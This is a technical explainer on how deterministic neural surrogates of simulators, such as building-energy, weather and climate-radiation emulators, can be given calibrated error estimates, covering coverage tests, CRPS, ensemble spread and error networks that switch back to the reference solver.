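# Calibrated error estimates for deterministic neural surrogates

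## What a neural surrogate's error is and what calibration means

A computer simulation calculates how a system behaves from the equations that govern it. For example, an architect who wants to know how much heating a planned office will need can describe the building to a program such as EnergyPlus, which solves the equations of heat flow for that design. *Using Bayesian deep learning approaches for uncertainty-aware building energy surrogate models* (Westermann and Evins, 2020) studies one such office, with each design described by 35 numbers, such as wall insulation and pump efficiency. The program returns twelve measures of the design's energy performance. One run takes about two minutes and ten seconds, which is too slow for comparing hundreds of thousands of designs.

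A neural surrogate is a neural network that stands in for such a program. Westermann and Evins ran the simulation 10,000 times on designs spread evenly over the range of possibilities, about fifteen days of computing on a single processor. They then adjusted the network's weights until its outputs came close to the program's. The network produces its output in under a second. Here it replaces the whole calculation, but often a surrogate replaces only the slow part. In a simulation of moving atoms, for instance, a network may supply the energies that would otherwise come from quantum chemistry, while ordinary code still moves the atoms. The classical calculation that the network imitates is called the reference solver. A surrogate is deterministic if it always returns the same single output for the same input.

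The office surrogate scored above 0.99 on all twelve outputs on R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect. On the worst output, though, a tenth of the test designs were off by more than 20%, and nothing in the network's answer distinguished those designs from the rest. An error estimate is meant to supply this missing information as a number, band or bound that indicates how large the error on a given input may be, without a run of the reference solver on that input.

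### An error that repeats exactly

The reference solver's output on input x is f(x), the surrogate's is s(x), and the surrogate error is e(x) = s(x) − f(x). Once training is over, f and s are both fixed functions of x, so the error is too. *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments* (Sacks, Welch and colleagues, 1989) bases its statistical treatment of simulations on the fact that running the code again with the same inputs gives the same result. Repeating a query therefore gives the same error each time, and averaging the repeats does not reduce it. Running the solver for two minutes and ten seconds gives the exact error for an office design, whereas a doctor predicting how a patient will respond to a drug has no solver to compute the true response.

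The surrogate error does not include the solver's error relative to the real world. If EnergyPlus's predictions for real buildings are wrong, a surrogate with zero error makes the same wrong predictions. *Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs* (O'Hagan, 2004) treats the mismatch between solver and reality separately, as model discrepancy.

Probability can describe missing information as well as randomness, so it can be used for a quantity with nothing random in it, as Hennig, Osborne and Girolami (2015) argue in *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations*. The area under a known curve is one definite number, but someone who has evaluated the curve at only twenty points is still uncertain about the area. O'Hagan applies the same idea to simulators. His emulator, a statistical stand-in for the simulator, gives a probability distribution for f(x) that has no width at inputs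 where the simulator has already run and widens away from them. He checks the widths with extra runs. He also found that neural networks typically allow too little uncertainty between their training points, a complaint that has persisted.

### Where the error comes from

Uncertainty about an output can have three sources. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the outcome that remains when every input is fixed. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited training data or imperfect training, and shrinks as these improve. Misspecification is the error that would remain even with unlimited data, because no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the reference solver everywhere.

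A deterministic reference solver removes the aleatoric part, provided the surrogate receives the same inputs as the solver. This also removes most of the reason to judge a surrogate by the spread of samples from a generative model, since that spread describes a variety of possible outcomes. Variation can still enter through the inputs. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) gives the example of a water-quality simulator whose output differs between the rainfall of June 1990 and that of June 1991, but is fixed once the rainfall is fixed. If the surrogate received only the monthly total, many daily rainfall records would give it the same input while the solver gave a different answer for each, so there would again be a spread of possible outcomes.

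The two remaining parts add up in a simple way. Let s*(x) be the output of the best network that the chosen design allows. Then

|s(x) − f(x)| ≤ |s*(x) − f(x)| + |s(x) − s*(x)|

where the first term on the right is misspecification and the second is epistemic. *Generative Neural Operators through Diffusion Last Layer* (2026) has this inequality in a more general form, for whole output distributions.

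The two terms can behave very differently, as when fitting a straight line to f(x) = x² for x between −1 and 1. The best line is flat, at height 1/3, with a root-mean-square error of about 0.30. With a million training points, the usual formula puts the uncertainty in the line's height at about 0.0003, but the line's error is still about 0.30.

*Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime* (Swinburne and Perez, 2024) shows that, in general, when a surrogate imitates a near-deterministic simulation and has far more training data than parameters, the uncertainty stated by Bayesian regression goes to zero while the misspecification error remains. This happens because Bayesian regression weights each parameter setting by how well it explains the data, and the weight concentrates on a single setting as data accumulate. Swinburne and Perez extend the warning to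 deep networks with finite training resources. Westermann and Evins, by contrast, treat their surrogate's uncertainty as purely epistemic and in theory reducible to zero with enough data. That holds only if some parameter setting of the network reproduces EnergyPlus exactly.

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict air pressure and friction on car bodies. One of their methods estimates two variances, an epistemic one and a residual one that the model learns from the errors left after fitting. Because the simulations are deterministic, they interpret the residual variance as model discrepancy (here, the surrogate's failure to reproduce the solver) rather than physical randomness. The epistemic standard deviation was about a tenth of the total. This fits Swinburne and Perez's account, but it is only suggestive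 because the method may underestimate the epistemic part.

### Coverage and pull

Many methods estimate error as a standard deviation σ(x). If errors are Gaussian, the band s(x) ± 1.96σ(x) should contain the true answer 95% of the time. Testing this requires reference solver results for a set of inputs.

Coverage is the share of those inputs for which the true answer lies inside the band. The pull, which statisticians call a z-score, is the error divided by the stated uncertainty, t(x) = e(x)/σ(x). If the stated uncertainties are right on average, the root mean square of the pull is 1. A value of 2 means that errors are typically twice as large as stated. *How to Trust Learned Loop Amplitudes* (2026), a paper on surrogates for particle-collision calculations, follows standard usage in calling an estimate underconfident when its coverage is above the stated level and overconfident when it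 is below. The paper treats the pull as an unreliable test when errors are not Gaussian, and checks coverage instead.

A calibration test has to use the true value. *Accurate Surrogate Amplitudes with Calibrated Uncertainties* (2024) gives a useful example of a quantity that leaves it out. The quantity takes many versions of a network drawn from a Bayesian method and divides each version's deviation from their average by their spread. The result has the right width by construction, however wrong all the versions are. It becomes a test only when the deviation is measured from the reference solver's answer instead of the average.

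An error estimate is calibrated when its stated coverage or size matches what is observed in testing. When the network, the solver and the estimate are all fixed, the only randomness in t(x) comes from the choice of x. A coverage of 95% therefore means 95% of the inputs in some population, and the percentage can change if the population does.

### One average, many kinds of input

An invented surrogate predicts heating demand for a test set of 1,000 offices, of which 950 are ordinary and 50 have all-glass fronts. Its error is 4 MWh on every ordinary office and 14 MWh on every glass one, too high as often as too low. Every prediction has the same estimated uncertainty, σ = 5 MWh. The mean squared error is 0.95 × 16 + 0.05 × 196 = 25, so the root mean square of the pull (the error divided by σ) is exactly 1. The 95% band, ±9.8 MWh, contains the true value for every ordinary office and for no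 glass one, so coverage is exactly 95%. The uncertainty estimate is therefore perfectly calibrated on this test set by both measures.

Now let the mix of designs change and keep everything else the same.

| Offices in use | Coverage of the 95% band | Root-mean-square pull |
|---|---|---|
| 95% ordinary, 5% glass | 95% | 1.00 |
| Ordinary only | 100% | 0.80 |
| Half and half | 50% | 2.06 |
| Glass only | 0% | 2.80 |

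An architect who specialises in glass would find every error band wrong. Westermann and Evins concede that their test has a version of this problem, because they drew its designs uniformly and real designers do not choose that way.

Marginal coverage is coverage on average over all inputs, while conditional coverage is coverage for each particular input or kind of input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions could hold for 95% of all patients but for none under 25, as long as older patients made up the difference.

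The glass offices also show a second weakness, which is that an uncertainty of 5 MWh on every answer is calibrated but doesn't help the architect decide which answers to distrust. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (Pernot, 2023) includes a constant uncertainty among its synthetic test cases. It passes both of the paper's tests of average calibration with a score of 1.00 but fails on adaptivity, Pernot's term for calibration at each value of the input features. In a related case, he shuffles correct uncertainties at random among the predictions. Comparing only the averages would miss this problem, because the average squared uncertainty still matches the average squared error, with a ratio of 0.98, but the variance of the pull rises to 53.8.

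In the office example, a better estimate is σ = 4 for ordinary offices and σ = 14 for glass ones. The pull then has a root mean square of 1 within each group, and so in any mixture of them. The 95% bands now contain every true answer, rather than 95% of them, because the errors within each group all have the same size and so are not Gaussian.

### Ranking, sizing and bounding

Error estimates serve three purposes, and an estimate can succeed at one and fail at another. Ranking orders inputs so that those with larger estimates tend to have larger errors. Sizing gives the magnitude of the error in physical units. Bounding gives a guaranteed upper limit on the error.

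In tests by Tangsali and colleagues, Monte Carlo dropout gave a useful ranking of the errors but underestimated their size. The method runs the network twenty times with randomly chosen parts switched off and takes the spread of the answers as σ. On cars of the type used in training, the root-mean-square pull was 4.27 and the nominal 95% bands covered only 51% of points. Yet the rank correlation between σ and the size of the error was 0.56, so σ tended to be larger in the regions of the car where the errors were larger. Multiplying σ by constants between 3.6 and 5.0, fitted on 100 other cars of that type, brought coverage to 94.8% without changing the ranking within each predicted quantity. A correlation of 0.56 is better than it looks, because even a perfect σ would not rank errors perfectly. As Pernot points out, a large uncertainty is compatible with a small error.

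Sizing is more fragile than ranking. On a dataset of air flow around wings, the same team fitted the scale at angles of attack (the tilt of the wing against the flow) that the training data covered, and tested up to about 2.5 degrees beyond them. For a method based on Gaussian processes, the kind of statistical model that O'Hagan uses for emulators, the root-mean-square pull rose to 4.66, though its σ still ranked errors, with a correlation of 0.68. Dropout's pull rose only to 2.05, but this comparison favors dropout, because its predictions were already much poorer within the training range.

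A bound is a stronger guarantee than either. For a fixed network and a deterministic solver, the band at one particular input either contains the truth or does not, so coverage there is 0% or 100%. A band that held for every input would be a bound on e(x), which data alone cannot provide. Barber and colleagues show that any method that guarantees 95% coverage at every individual input, whatever the distribution of the data, must give bands of infinite average length at almost every input when inputs vary continuously. Weakening the requirement does not help much. If 95% coverage need hold only within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, a band with 99.5% coverage overall achieves it trivially, because even if all its failures fell in one such group, they would be at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues prove that no method does essentially better. A deterministic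 solver does not remove the problem, because without some assumption such as smoothness, f could take any value at an input nobody has run.

Weaker guarantees are still possible. Conformal prediction, which sets the width of a band from errors on held-out cases, guarantees marginal coverage. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes procedures that guarantee coverage within a large region fixed in advance, such as all glass offices. Bounds for a single input require other information, such as the residual, the amount by which the surrogate's answer fails to satisfy the governing equation.

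Many surrogates return a whole field rather than one number. A neural operator, for example, is a network that maps an entire input function to an entire solution function, such as the permeability at every point of a block of rock to the water pressure at every point. We must then distinguish coverage at individual points from coverage of the whole field. A band may contain the true value at 95% of points on average even if almost every true field falls outside it somewhere.

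### Handing inputs back to the solver

A user can combine the surrogate with the reference solver, which gives the true answer but takes more computation. Switching means choosing between the two during a computation, based on an error estimate. The estimate must take much less computation than the solver, because checking every answer against the solver would use up all the time the surrogate saves. Error estimates are most needed at shocks, moving fronts and collisions between bodies, where surrogates "fail silently", according to *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026).

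Westermann and Evins ranked test designs by estimated uncertainty and sent the most uncertain tenth to EnergyPlus. For heat supplied by a gas furnace, the 90th-percentile error fell from 24.9% to 18.9% among the designs left with the surrogate. Removing a random tenth would have left that figure roughly unchanged, so the gain came from the ranking. Tangsali and colleagues ran a similar exercise on whole cars and called the improvement modest.

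The deferral fraction is the share of evaluations sent back to the solver, and it limits how much time a surrogate can save. At a deferral fraction of a tenth, the average office takes 13 seconds of simulation plus about 0.8 seconds for the uncertainty estimate, compared with 130 seconds for simulating everything. This is about nine times faster, and a faster network could not raise the speed-up past ten because the 13 seconds of simulation would remain.

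Whether an error estimate needs the right size or only a good ranking depends on the rule that uses it. *Hybrid Neural World Models* keeps a chosen share of simulated trajectories on the surrogate and defers the rest, so its estimates only need to rank the trajectories well. In *ANCHOR* (2025), a neural operator advances a simulation through time, and the solver steps in when the estimated accumulated error passes a threshold. Because that threshold is in units of error, the estimates also need to be the right size.

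Simulations that advance in time add a further difficulty because they run in closed loop, with each output becoming part of the next input. An early error therefore moves later inputs away from those used to calibrate the estimate. The population of inputs then depends on the surrogate itself and on how often the solver corrects it, so the deferral fraction is hard to predict from a test set. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) recommends measuring this fraction in a short run of the actual simulation before building the switch.

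## Weather forecasting with deterministic and generative models

Weather centres traditionally forecast by solving the equations of atmospheric motion on a grid, starting from an estimate of the current weather. In 2023 Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a neural network that makes forecasts with far less computing. It takes in the recent state of the atmosphere, predicts the state a few hours later, and repeats the step on its own output to forecast days ahead. GraphCast is deterministic, like the office surrogate, but it is trained to imitate ERA5, a gridded record of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The correct output for a given input is therefore the weather that followed, which the input does not fully determine.

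### Averaging and sampling

GraphCast's training minimised the mean squared error. If Y is the outcome and s is the forecast, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

E(s − Y)² = Var(Y) + (s − E[Y])²

The single forecast that minimizes expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a passing front will leave a town with a 10 m/s wind from either the west or the east, with equal probability. The average wind is zero, which happens in neither case. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) reports that GraphCast's maps grow blurry at longer lead times, much like an average of many forecasts, and that its wind speeds are far too low.

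GenCast is a generative model trained to sample from the probability distribution of the next weather state, given the current state and the one before. At each forecast step, a network starts from random noise and refines it over many rounds, guided by the two known states, into a plausible change in the weather over the next 12 hours. GenCast adds this change to the current state to get the next one, and thirty steps make a 15-day forecast. Starting from different noise gives a different forecast, and fifty such forecasts make an ensemble.

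The noise makes the forecasts vary, and this variation represents information missing from the input. GenCast receives six surface variables, and six more at each of 13 heights, on a grid with points about 25 km apart. A single thundercloud can fall between grid points, so many different atmospheres share the same gridded values, and small differences between them grow over the following days. The current state is also only an estimate, so GenCast starts its ensemble members from slightly different versions of it, which reflect the uncertainty in the reanalysis. In the last section's terms, the spread in the forecasts is aleatoric because it remains when the model's input is fixed, even if the atmosphere obeys deterministic equations. GenCast's predicted tracks for Typhoon Hagibis covered a wide range of paths seven days before it reached Japan in October 2019 and a small range one day before.

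Both kinds of model have successors in daily use. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of each. It introduced the deterministic AIFS Single in February 2025. ECMWF (2025) announced the ensemble version, AIFS ENS, which produces 51 forecasts per run, on 1 July 2025. When it upgraded both in 2026, ECMWF stopped running GraphCast and three other experimental networks. Google has gone further towards ensembles. According to Google's *Model deprecation*, the GraphCast and GenCast datasets on its data services are deprecated from 29 July 2026, and users who prefer a single forecast can take the mean of an ensemble. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newest model, which issues a 64-member, 15-day forecast every hour.

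AIFS ENS and WeatherNext 3 sample differently from GenCast. They feed random numbers into an otherwise deterministic network, so each member needs only one run of the network per step. Google says this made WeatherNext 2, the predecessor of WeatherNext 3, eight times faster than GenCast. Such networks learn from a loss function that rewards a suitable spread across the ensemble.

### Scoring a distribution against one outcome

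That loss function is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For a forecast distribution F and an observed outcome y,

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from F. The first term is the average distance from the draws to the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread. Lower scores are better. If F is a single value, the second term vanishes and the score is the absolute error.

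Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be 18°C or 22°C with equal probability. A forecast of exactly 20°C scores 2 either way, and a forecast of exactly 18°C scores 0 or 4, which averages 2. A forecast that gives 18°C and 22°C equal probability has an average distance of 2 from the outcome. Two independent draws from it also differ by 2 on average, and subtracting half that difference gives a score of 2 − 1 = 1. In general, no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, even when that distribution is a single point. If the temperature is certain to be 20°C, the exact forecast scores 0 and the spread-out one still scores 1.

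CRPS measures accuracy and calibration together, so forecasters also use two tests of calibration alone. The spread–skill ratio divides the standard deviation of the ensemble by the root-mean-square error of its mean. A ratio near 1 means the spread matches the typical error, and a lower ratio means overconfidence. To build a rank histogram, forecasters sort the members of each ensemble and record where the outcome falls among them. With 50 members, the outcome should land in each of the 51 positions equally often over many forecasts. A U-shaped histogram means outcomes fall too often near or beyond the edges of the ensemble.

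GenCast had a significantly better CRPS than ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time. Its spread–skill ratio was usually close to 1, and its rank histograms tended to be flat. Price and colleagues note that these tests treat a single best estimate of the weather as exact, which favors ensembles with too little spread at short lead times. *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (2026) presents ASTRA, a model that improves on the physics-based ensemble in 98% of combinations and whose spread also grows to match its error.

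Sampling does not guarantee the right spread. *HRRRCast* (2025), a diffusion model for regional forecasts, has too little, with an average spread-to-error ratio of 0.6. Its ensemble members differ only in their noise, and its developers plan to vary the starting state as well. AIFS ENS has too much spread in a range of upper-air variables, as Lang and Magnusson (2025) report in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*. This is probably because the network starts from perturbations that ECMWF sized for its physics-based ensemble, which makes larger errors.

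### Deterministic emulators from perturbed starts

A deterministic emulator can also produce an ensemble if it starts from many slightly different states. Price and colleagues tried this with GraphCast, using the same perturbed states as for GenCast. The spread was too small, so they added further random perturbations. Even then the ensemble was consistently overconfident, with spread-skill ratios below 1 and U-shaped rank histograms. The GraphCast ensemble beat the physics-based ensemble on only 27% of targets, mostly at short lead times, and GenCast beat the GraphCast ensemble on 99.6%.

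Lang and Magnusson attribute part of the deficit to training on squared error, which smooths the forecast fields and so reduces the differences between members. GraphCast also adds no randomness after the initial conditions. At each step it predicts something close to the average next state, so members that start nearly alike don't diverge through random sampling as GenCast's do.

*On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) compares ensembles made from several deterministic networks with several perturbation methods, from simple random noise to methods that use the forecast model itself to build the perturbations. Beyond about five days, the choice of perturbation method explains only a small fraction of the variation in CRPS and spread, and the choice of network explains far more.

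In physics-based models, very small perturbations grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, which is known as the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found no such growth in deterministic or generative AI weather models, although larger perturbations grew much as they do in physics-based models. They attribute the difference to training data that leave out small and fast processes. To test this, they trained twelve networks with the same architecture and loss on a simplified chaotic system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals lacked the butterfly effect. Those trained on all the variables at the solver's time step reproduced something close to it, though their forecast errors were about seven times larger.

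Pangu-Weather, a deterministic model with separate networks for steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, behaved similarly. The 24-hour network amplified tiny perturbations slowly and stayed skilful for 9.3 days, while the 1-hour network amplified them quickly and stayed skilful for only 2.0 days. Slower growth of the spread therefore accompanied greater accuracy between these two networks, but for a reason unrelated to the error on any particular day.

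Perturbing the input measures a surrogate's sensitivity, not its error. If a surrogate returned f(x) + 0.1 everywhere, where f is the true function, every member of a perturbed ensemble would be wrong by 0.1. The spread between members would be the same as for the true function, so it would not reflect the error.

### One right answer

A single Tuesday can't show whether a 30% chance of rain was the right forecast, because it either rains or it doesn't, and nobody can rerun the day. Forecasters can therefore check an ensemble's spread only over many forecasts, each with one outcome, and even a well-calibrated ensemble should sometimes miss. By contrast, EnergyPlus always gives the same answer for a given office design from the last section, so the distribution of possible answers has no width and the surrogate's error on that design is definite.

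Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues (2026) state in *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* that the ideal target for a generative surrogate of a deterministic simulator is a point mass on the solver's answer. A perfectly trained model would therefore return the same sample every time for a given input, and its spread would correctly be zero everywhere because only one outcome is possible. Any spread in a real model comes from imperfect training, and nothing forces it to match the size of the error.

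A recent argument for generative surrogates depends on the same distinction. Chakraborty, Kim and Maulik (2026), in *Adaptive Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Data and Model Fusion of Complex Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, show that the error E after t steps of a surrogate obeys

E(t) ≤ ε + L · E(t − 1)

where ε is the largest error in a single step and L is the most by which the surrogate can magnify a difference between two inputs. With L = 1.1 and ε = 0.01, for example, the bound reaches 0.57 after twenty steps. A generative surrogate can in principle bring ε down to zero. A deterministic one cannot bring it below a floor V\*, the standard deviation of the next state for a fixed current state, taken where it is largest. They justify a positive V\* by treating chaotic flows as random, since tiny differences in the state grow quickly. That is reasonable when the surrogate sees a coarse or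 partial state, as weather models do. If it receives everything the solver uses, the solver produces one next state, V\* is zero and the floor disappears.

A generative surrogate can also have a large error where its predicted uncertainty is small. Suppose the solver's answer at some input is 1.00, and the surrogate's samples there have a mean of 1.10 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The 95% band runs from 1.08 to 1.12, and the error is ten times the standard deviation. Drawing more samples only estimates the surrogate's mean more precisely, to within about 0.001 with a hundred samples and 0.0001 with ten thousand. It can't reveal the error, because the surrogate could produce the same samples at an input where the solver's answer is 1.10. The CRPS in the example is 0.094, almost as bad as the 0.10 for a single prediction of 1.10, but calculating it requires the solver's answer.

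A weather forecaster can soon check every forecast against the observed weather, but the user of a surrogate has to run the solver to get the right answer.

### When leftover spread tracks the error

Defenders of generative surrogates start from the fact that real ones are not perfectly trained. *Generative Neural Operators through Diffusion Last Layer* proposes that when the solver is deterministic, the remaining variation among a diffusion model's samples comes from limited data, approximation error or incomplete training, and so could serve as a rough indicator of epistemic uncertainty. The paper calls this a heuristic with no calibrated guarantee.

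A more specific reason to expect useful spread from noise-trained networks is that training on CRPS rewards it even though the solver is deterministic. Suppose the solver's output contains a fine ripple that the network is too coarse to follow, so that among similar inputs the output is sometimes 0.1 above the network's best guess and sometimes 0.1 below. That best guess has a CRPS of 0.1, while a network that returns the upper or lower value with equal probability has a CRPS of 0.05. The resulting spread reflects the network's own error, and can include misspecification, which the Bayesian fits that Swinburne and Perez studied leave out.

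But the network learns this spread from its errors on the training data, which it usually fits better than new data. Rasp and colleagues identify this as a cause of too little spread in weather models, and WeatherNext 3 has two remedies. Its ensemble combines two separately trained networks (WeatherNext 2 used four), and epistemic dropout switches off random parts of each network. During training, all members share the same dropout pattern, so the network cannot use dropout to produce the spread that the loss function rewards. During forecasting, each member gets its own pattern, which adds spread beyond what the network learned. Rasp and colleagues found this addition important for preserving spread in their larger model.

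Greenbury and colleagues tested whether the spread is large enough when the equations are deterministic. They trained two networks of about 80 million parameters on each of four simulated systems: a spreading vortex, smoke rising in a fluid, a pattern-forming chemical reaction, and a quantum fluid stirred by a laser. One network was noise-trained, and the other used flow matching, a relative of diffusion, on a compressed version of the fields. Neither network receives the phase of the laser's motion, so in that system the same input may have slightly different correct outcomes. The table gives results for a single prediction of four time steps. Coverage error is the average gap between stated and observed coverage, over bands from 5% to 95%.

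| System | Noise-trained: spread–skill ratio | Noise-trained: coverage error | Flow matching: spread–skill ratio | Flow matching: coverage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vortex | 1.07 | 0.04 | 1.31 | 0.02 |
| Smoke | 1.16 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Chemical patterns | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Quantum fluid | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

The noise-trained networks do reasonably well on two systems. For smoke, their spread–skill ratio of 1.16 suggests too much spread, yet their bands contained the truth too rarely. The ratio compares two averages, which a few regions with large values can dominate, so it can fail to reveal bands that are too narrow elsewhere.

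The results were worse in closed loop, where each network ran for 100 steps on its own output. Nominal 90% bands contained the truth 43% to 87% of the time for the noise-trained networks, depending on the system, and 34% to 65% of the time for flow matching. Part of the shortfall comes from using only ten samples. Even if the truth were another draw from the model, it would fall between the smallest and largest of ten samples only nine times in eleven, or 82%. The small sample size cannot explain coverage near 40%, or the decline over time. On the smoke system, coverage fell from 73% at the first step to 37% at the last for the noise-trained network, and from 60% to 19% for flow matching, as the spread did not keep up with the accumulating error.

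The spread also depends on choices unrelated to the solver, such as the sampler's settings, so it doesn't reflect error alone. Flow matching produces a sample by following a path in small numerical steps, and Greenbury and colleagues found that taking fewer steps left the error almost unchanged but could reduce coverage. Running flow matching on the full fields instead of the compressed ones substantially improved its coverage.

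*Generative Neural Operators through Diffusion Last Layer* reports tests on deterministic equations with rollouts of 100 steps. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic one-dimensional equation, the spread–skill ratio was 0.949. On Kolmogorov flow, a forced two-dimensional flow, it was 0.620, so errors were about 1.6 times as large as the spread. The ratios were similar for a diffusion model on the full grid (0.961 and 0.601) and a plain neural operator with dropout (0.975 and 0.546), which suggests that diffusion contributes little to the agreement between spread and error on the easier Kuramoto–Sivashinsky problem. Chaos may explain some of that agreement. Once a rollout no longer depends on its initial state, the samples and the truth are like independent draws from the same long-run distribution, and the ratio approaches 1 however poor the individual steps were.

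Greenbury and colleagues corrected most of the shortfall in coverage with conformal prediction. They ran the solver for about 100 extra trajectories and widened each band by a factor that would have covered the errors on those runs. The 90% bands then had an average coverage of 90% to 92% on three of the four systems. For smoke, the median band had to be 2.9 times wider for the noise-trained network and 6.7 times wider for flow matching. For the chemical patterns, the noise-trained network's bands had to be 18 times wider. The correction held on average but not for each kind of input. On a separate set of chemical runs, the widened bands covered 69% of the truth for maze-like patterns and 100% for moving spots. The method relied on the extra solver runs to estimate the size of the error and used the samples only for the bands' initial shape.

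Spread learned from past errors can also go out of date. ECMWF's networks start from its operational estimate of the current weather. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that when ECMWF changed how it produces that estimate, errors in the first version of AIFS rose by up to 20% for temperature near the ground. If an ensemble's spread matched its error before such a change and then stayed the same, a 20% rise in error would lower the ratio of spread to error from 1 to 0.83. ECMWF retrained the networks on data from the new system, which largely removed the problem.

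Another approach is to learn the error directly. Chakraborty and colleagues wanted to place sensors where their diffusion surrogate of a turbulent flow was least reliable. They used ensemble spread as one guide and, as an alternative, a smaller second network that predicts the surrogate's error from the current state. This network learns from differences between the surrogate's forecasts and the true next states, so it has information about the error that the ensemble alone does not contain. Running it takes a small fraction of the computing needed for one evaluation of the surrogate. Its output ranks locations by predicted error but does not give the size of the error, because they rescaled the errors in each snapshot to a common size before training. They did this because the typical error varied by two orders of magnitude between snapshots.

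## Climate models that use a second network to predict the first one's error

Climate modellers trained a separate network on a surrogate's errors long before Chakraborty and colleagues did so for turbulence. In *Neural network approach for robust and fast calculation of physical processes*, Krasnopolsky, Fox-Rabinovitz and colleagues (2008) used such a network to choose between a surrogate and the original code in every column of air at every time step. Their error network predicts errors in physical units, so they could compare its output with a fixed limit. They called the combination a compound parameterization.

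### Small networks in place of physics routines

A climate model divides the atmosphere into columns of grid boxes, often 100 km or more across, and solves the equations of air motion on that grid. Clouds and turbulence are too small for the grid, and radiation has its own equations, so separate routines called parameterizations compute these processes. A radiation routine takes the temperature, humidity and clouds at each height in a column and returns the heating rate at each height, in kelvin per day. Krasnopolsky (2020), in *Using Machine Learning for Model Physics*, describes every such routine as a mapping from one list of numbers to another, which a neural network can approximate.

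In the Community Atmosphere Model, which the 2008 team used, these routines took about 70% of the computing time, and radiation took the largest share. The team's emulator of the shortwave (sunlight) routine had more than 200 inputs, about 50 outputs and a single hidden layer of 55 units, and ran about 20 times faster than the original. A similar emulator for longwave (heat) radiation ran about 150 times faster. Networks this small can be enough because, as Krasnopolsky points out, they only have to match how the outputs depend on the inputs. That dependence can be simple even when the routine has to solve many equations that take a long time to compute.

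The shortwave routine is deterministic. The heating its emulator returns changes the temperatures the emulator receives later, so the emulator runs in closed loop. On a year of test data, the emulator's root-mean-square error was 0.19 K/day, but its largest error was 46.1 K/day. Krasnopolsky and colleagues attribute such errors to inputs that the training data barely covered. With hundreds of input numbers, no training set covers every "far corner" of the possible states.

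### The error network and its threshold

To measure the emulator's error on a column x, the team ran the original routine on the same input and combined the differences at all heights into one number:

r(x) = √( (1/L) Σⱼ (sⱼ(x) − fⱼ(x))² )

Here L is the number of heights, and sⱼ and fⱼ are the heating rates at height j from the emulator and the original routine. They then trained a second network to predict r(x) from the emulator's inputs. In the climate model, this error network runs first. If it predicts an error of 0.5 K/day or less, the emulator supplies the heating rates. Otherwise, the original routine does.

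The team chose the threshold of 0.5 by trying several values in 50-year simulations. It is roughly the average of r(x) plus two standard deviations, and it stopped errors from building up without noticeably slowing the model. Because the threshold was tuned this way, the exact size of the predictions matters less. If the error network had predicted half the true error everywhere, a threshold of 0.25 would have led to the same choices.

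Krasnopolsky and colleagues also considered a simpler check of whether the emulator's outputs look statistically consistent, like the checks forecasters run on weather observations. They rejected it because it raised too many false alarms, each of which triggers an unnecessary run of the original routine.

On more than 100,000 test columns, the predicted and actual errors had a correlation of 0.87. The relationship was linear for small errors and nonlinear for larger ones. The table shows how the switch affected heating rates in the test year, when it sent less than 1% of columns to the original routine.

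| Error in heating rate, K/day | Emulator alone | With the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Average error (bias) | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Root-mean-square error | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Root-mean-square error, lowest level | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Largest negative error | −46.1 | −9.2 |
| Largest positive error | 13.6 | 9.5 |

The fall from 0.19 to 0.17 cuts the total squared error by about a fifth. At the lowest level, the cut is about half. The columns the error network identified therefore held far more than their share of the error.

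The error network also missed some large errors. The model has 26 levels, so an error of 9.5 K/day at one level means that r(x) for that column is at least 9.5/√26, or about 1.9 K/day. That is well over three times the threshold, yet the error network did not reject the column. The switch made very large errors much rarer but did not bound them.

### Fifty simulated years

In the 50-year simulations, the original routine usually handled between 0.05% and 0.1% of grid points at each time step, and always less than about 0.6%. If the emulator takes a twentieth of the original's time, sending 0.1% of grid points back reduces the speed-up only from 20 to 19.6, and sending 0.6% back reduces it to 17.9. These figures exclude the error network's running time, which must have been small, because Krasnopolsky and colleagues report that the whole arrangement ran about 20 times as fast as the original.

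Without the switch, the emulator's typical error doubled from about 0.07 to 0.14 K/day between years 24 and 25 of one simulation. The error network predicted this rise well, and the rise disappeared with the switch on. The climate model was not in danger of failing, however. The same team had already simulated 50 years with unchecked emulators for both kinds of radiation and obtained a climate almost identical to that of the original code.

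The error check mattered more in an ocean wave model. Calculating exactly how waves exchange energy takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computing as the rest of that model combined. A neural emulator was about 100,000 times faster, but the model became unstable within hours of simulated time. The emulator's errors pushed the waves into states unlike its training data, where it was even less accurate, and the simulated waves failed to grow.

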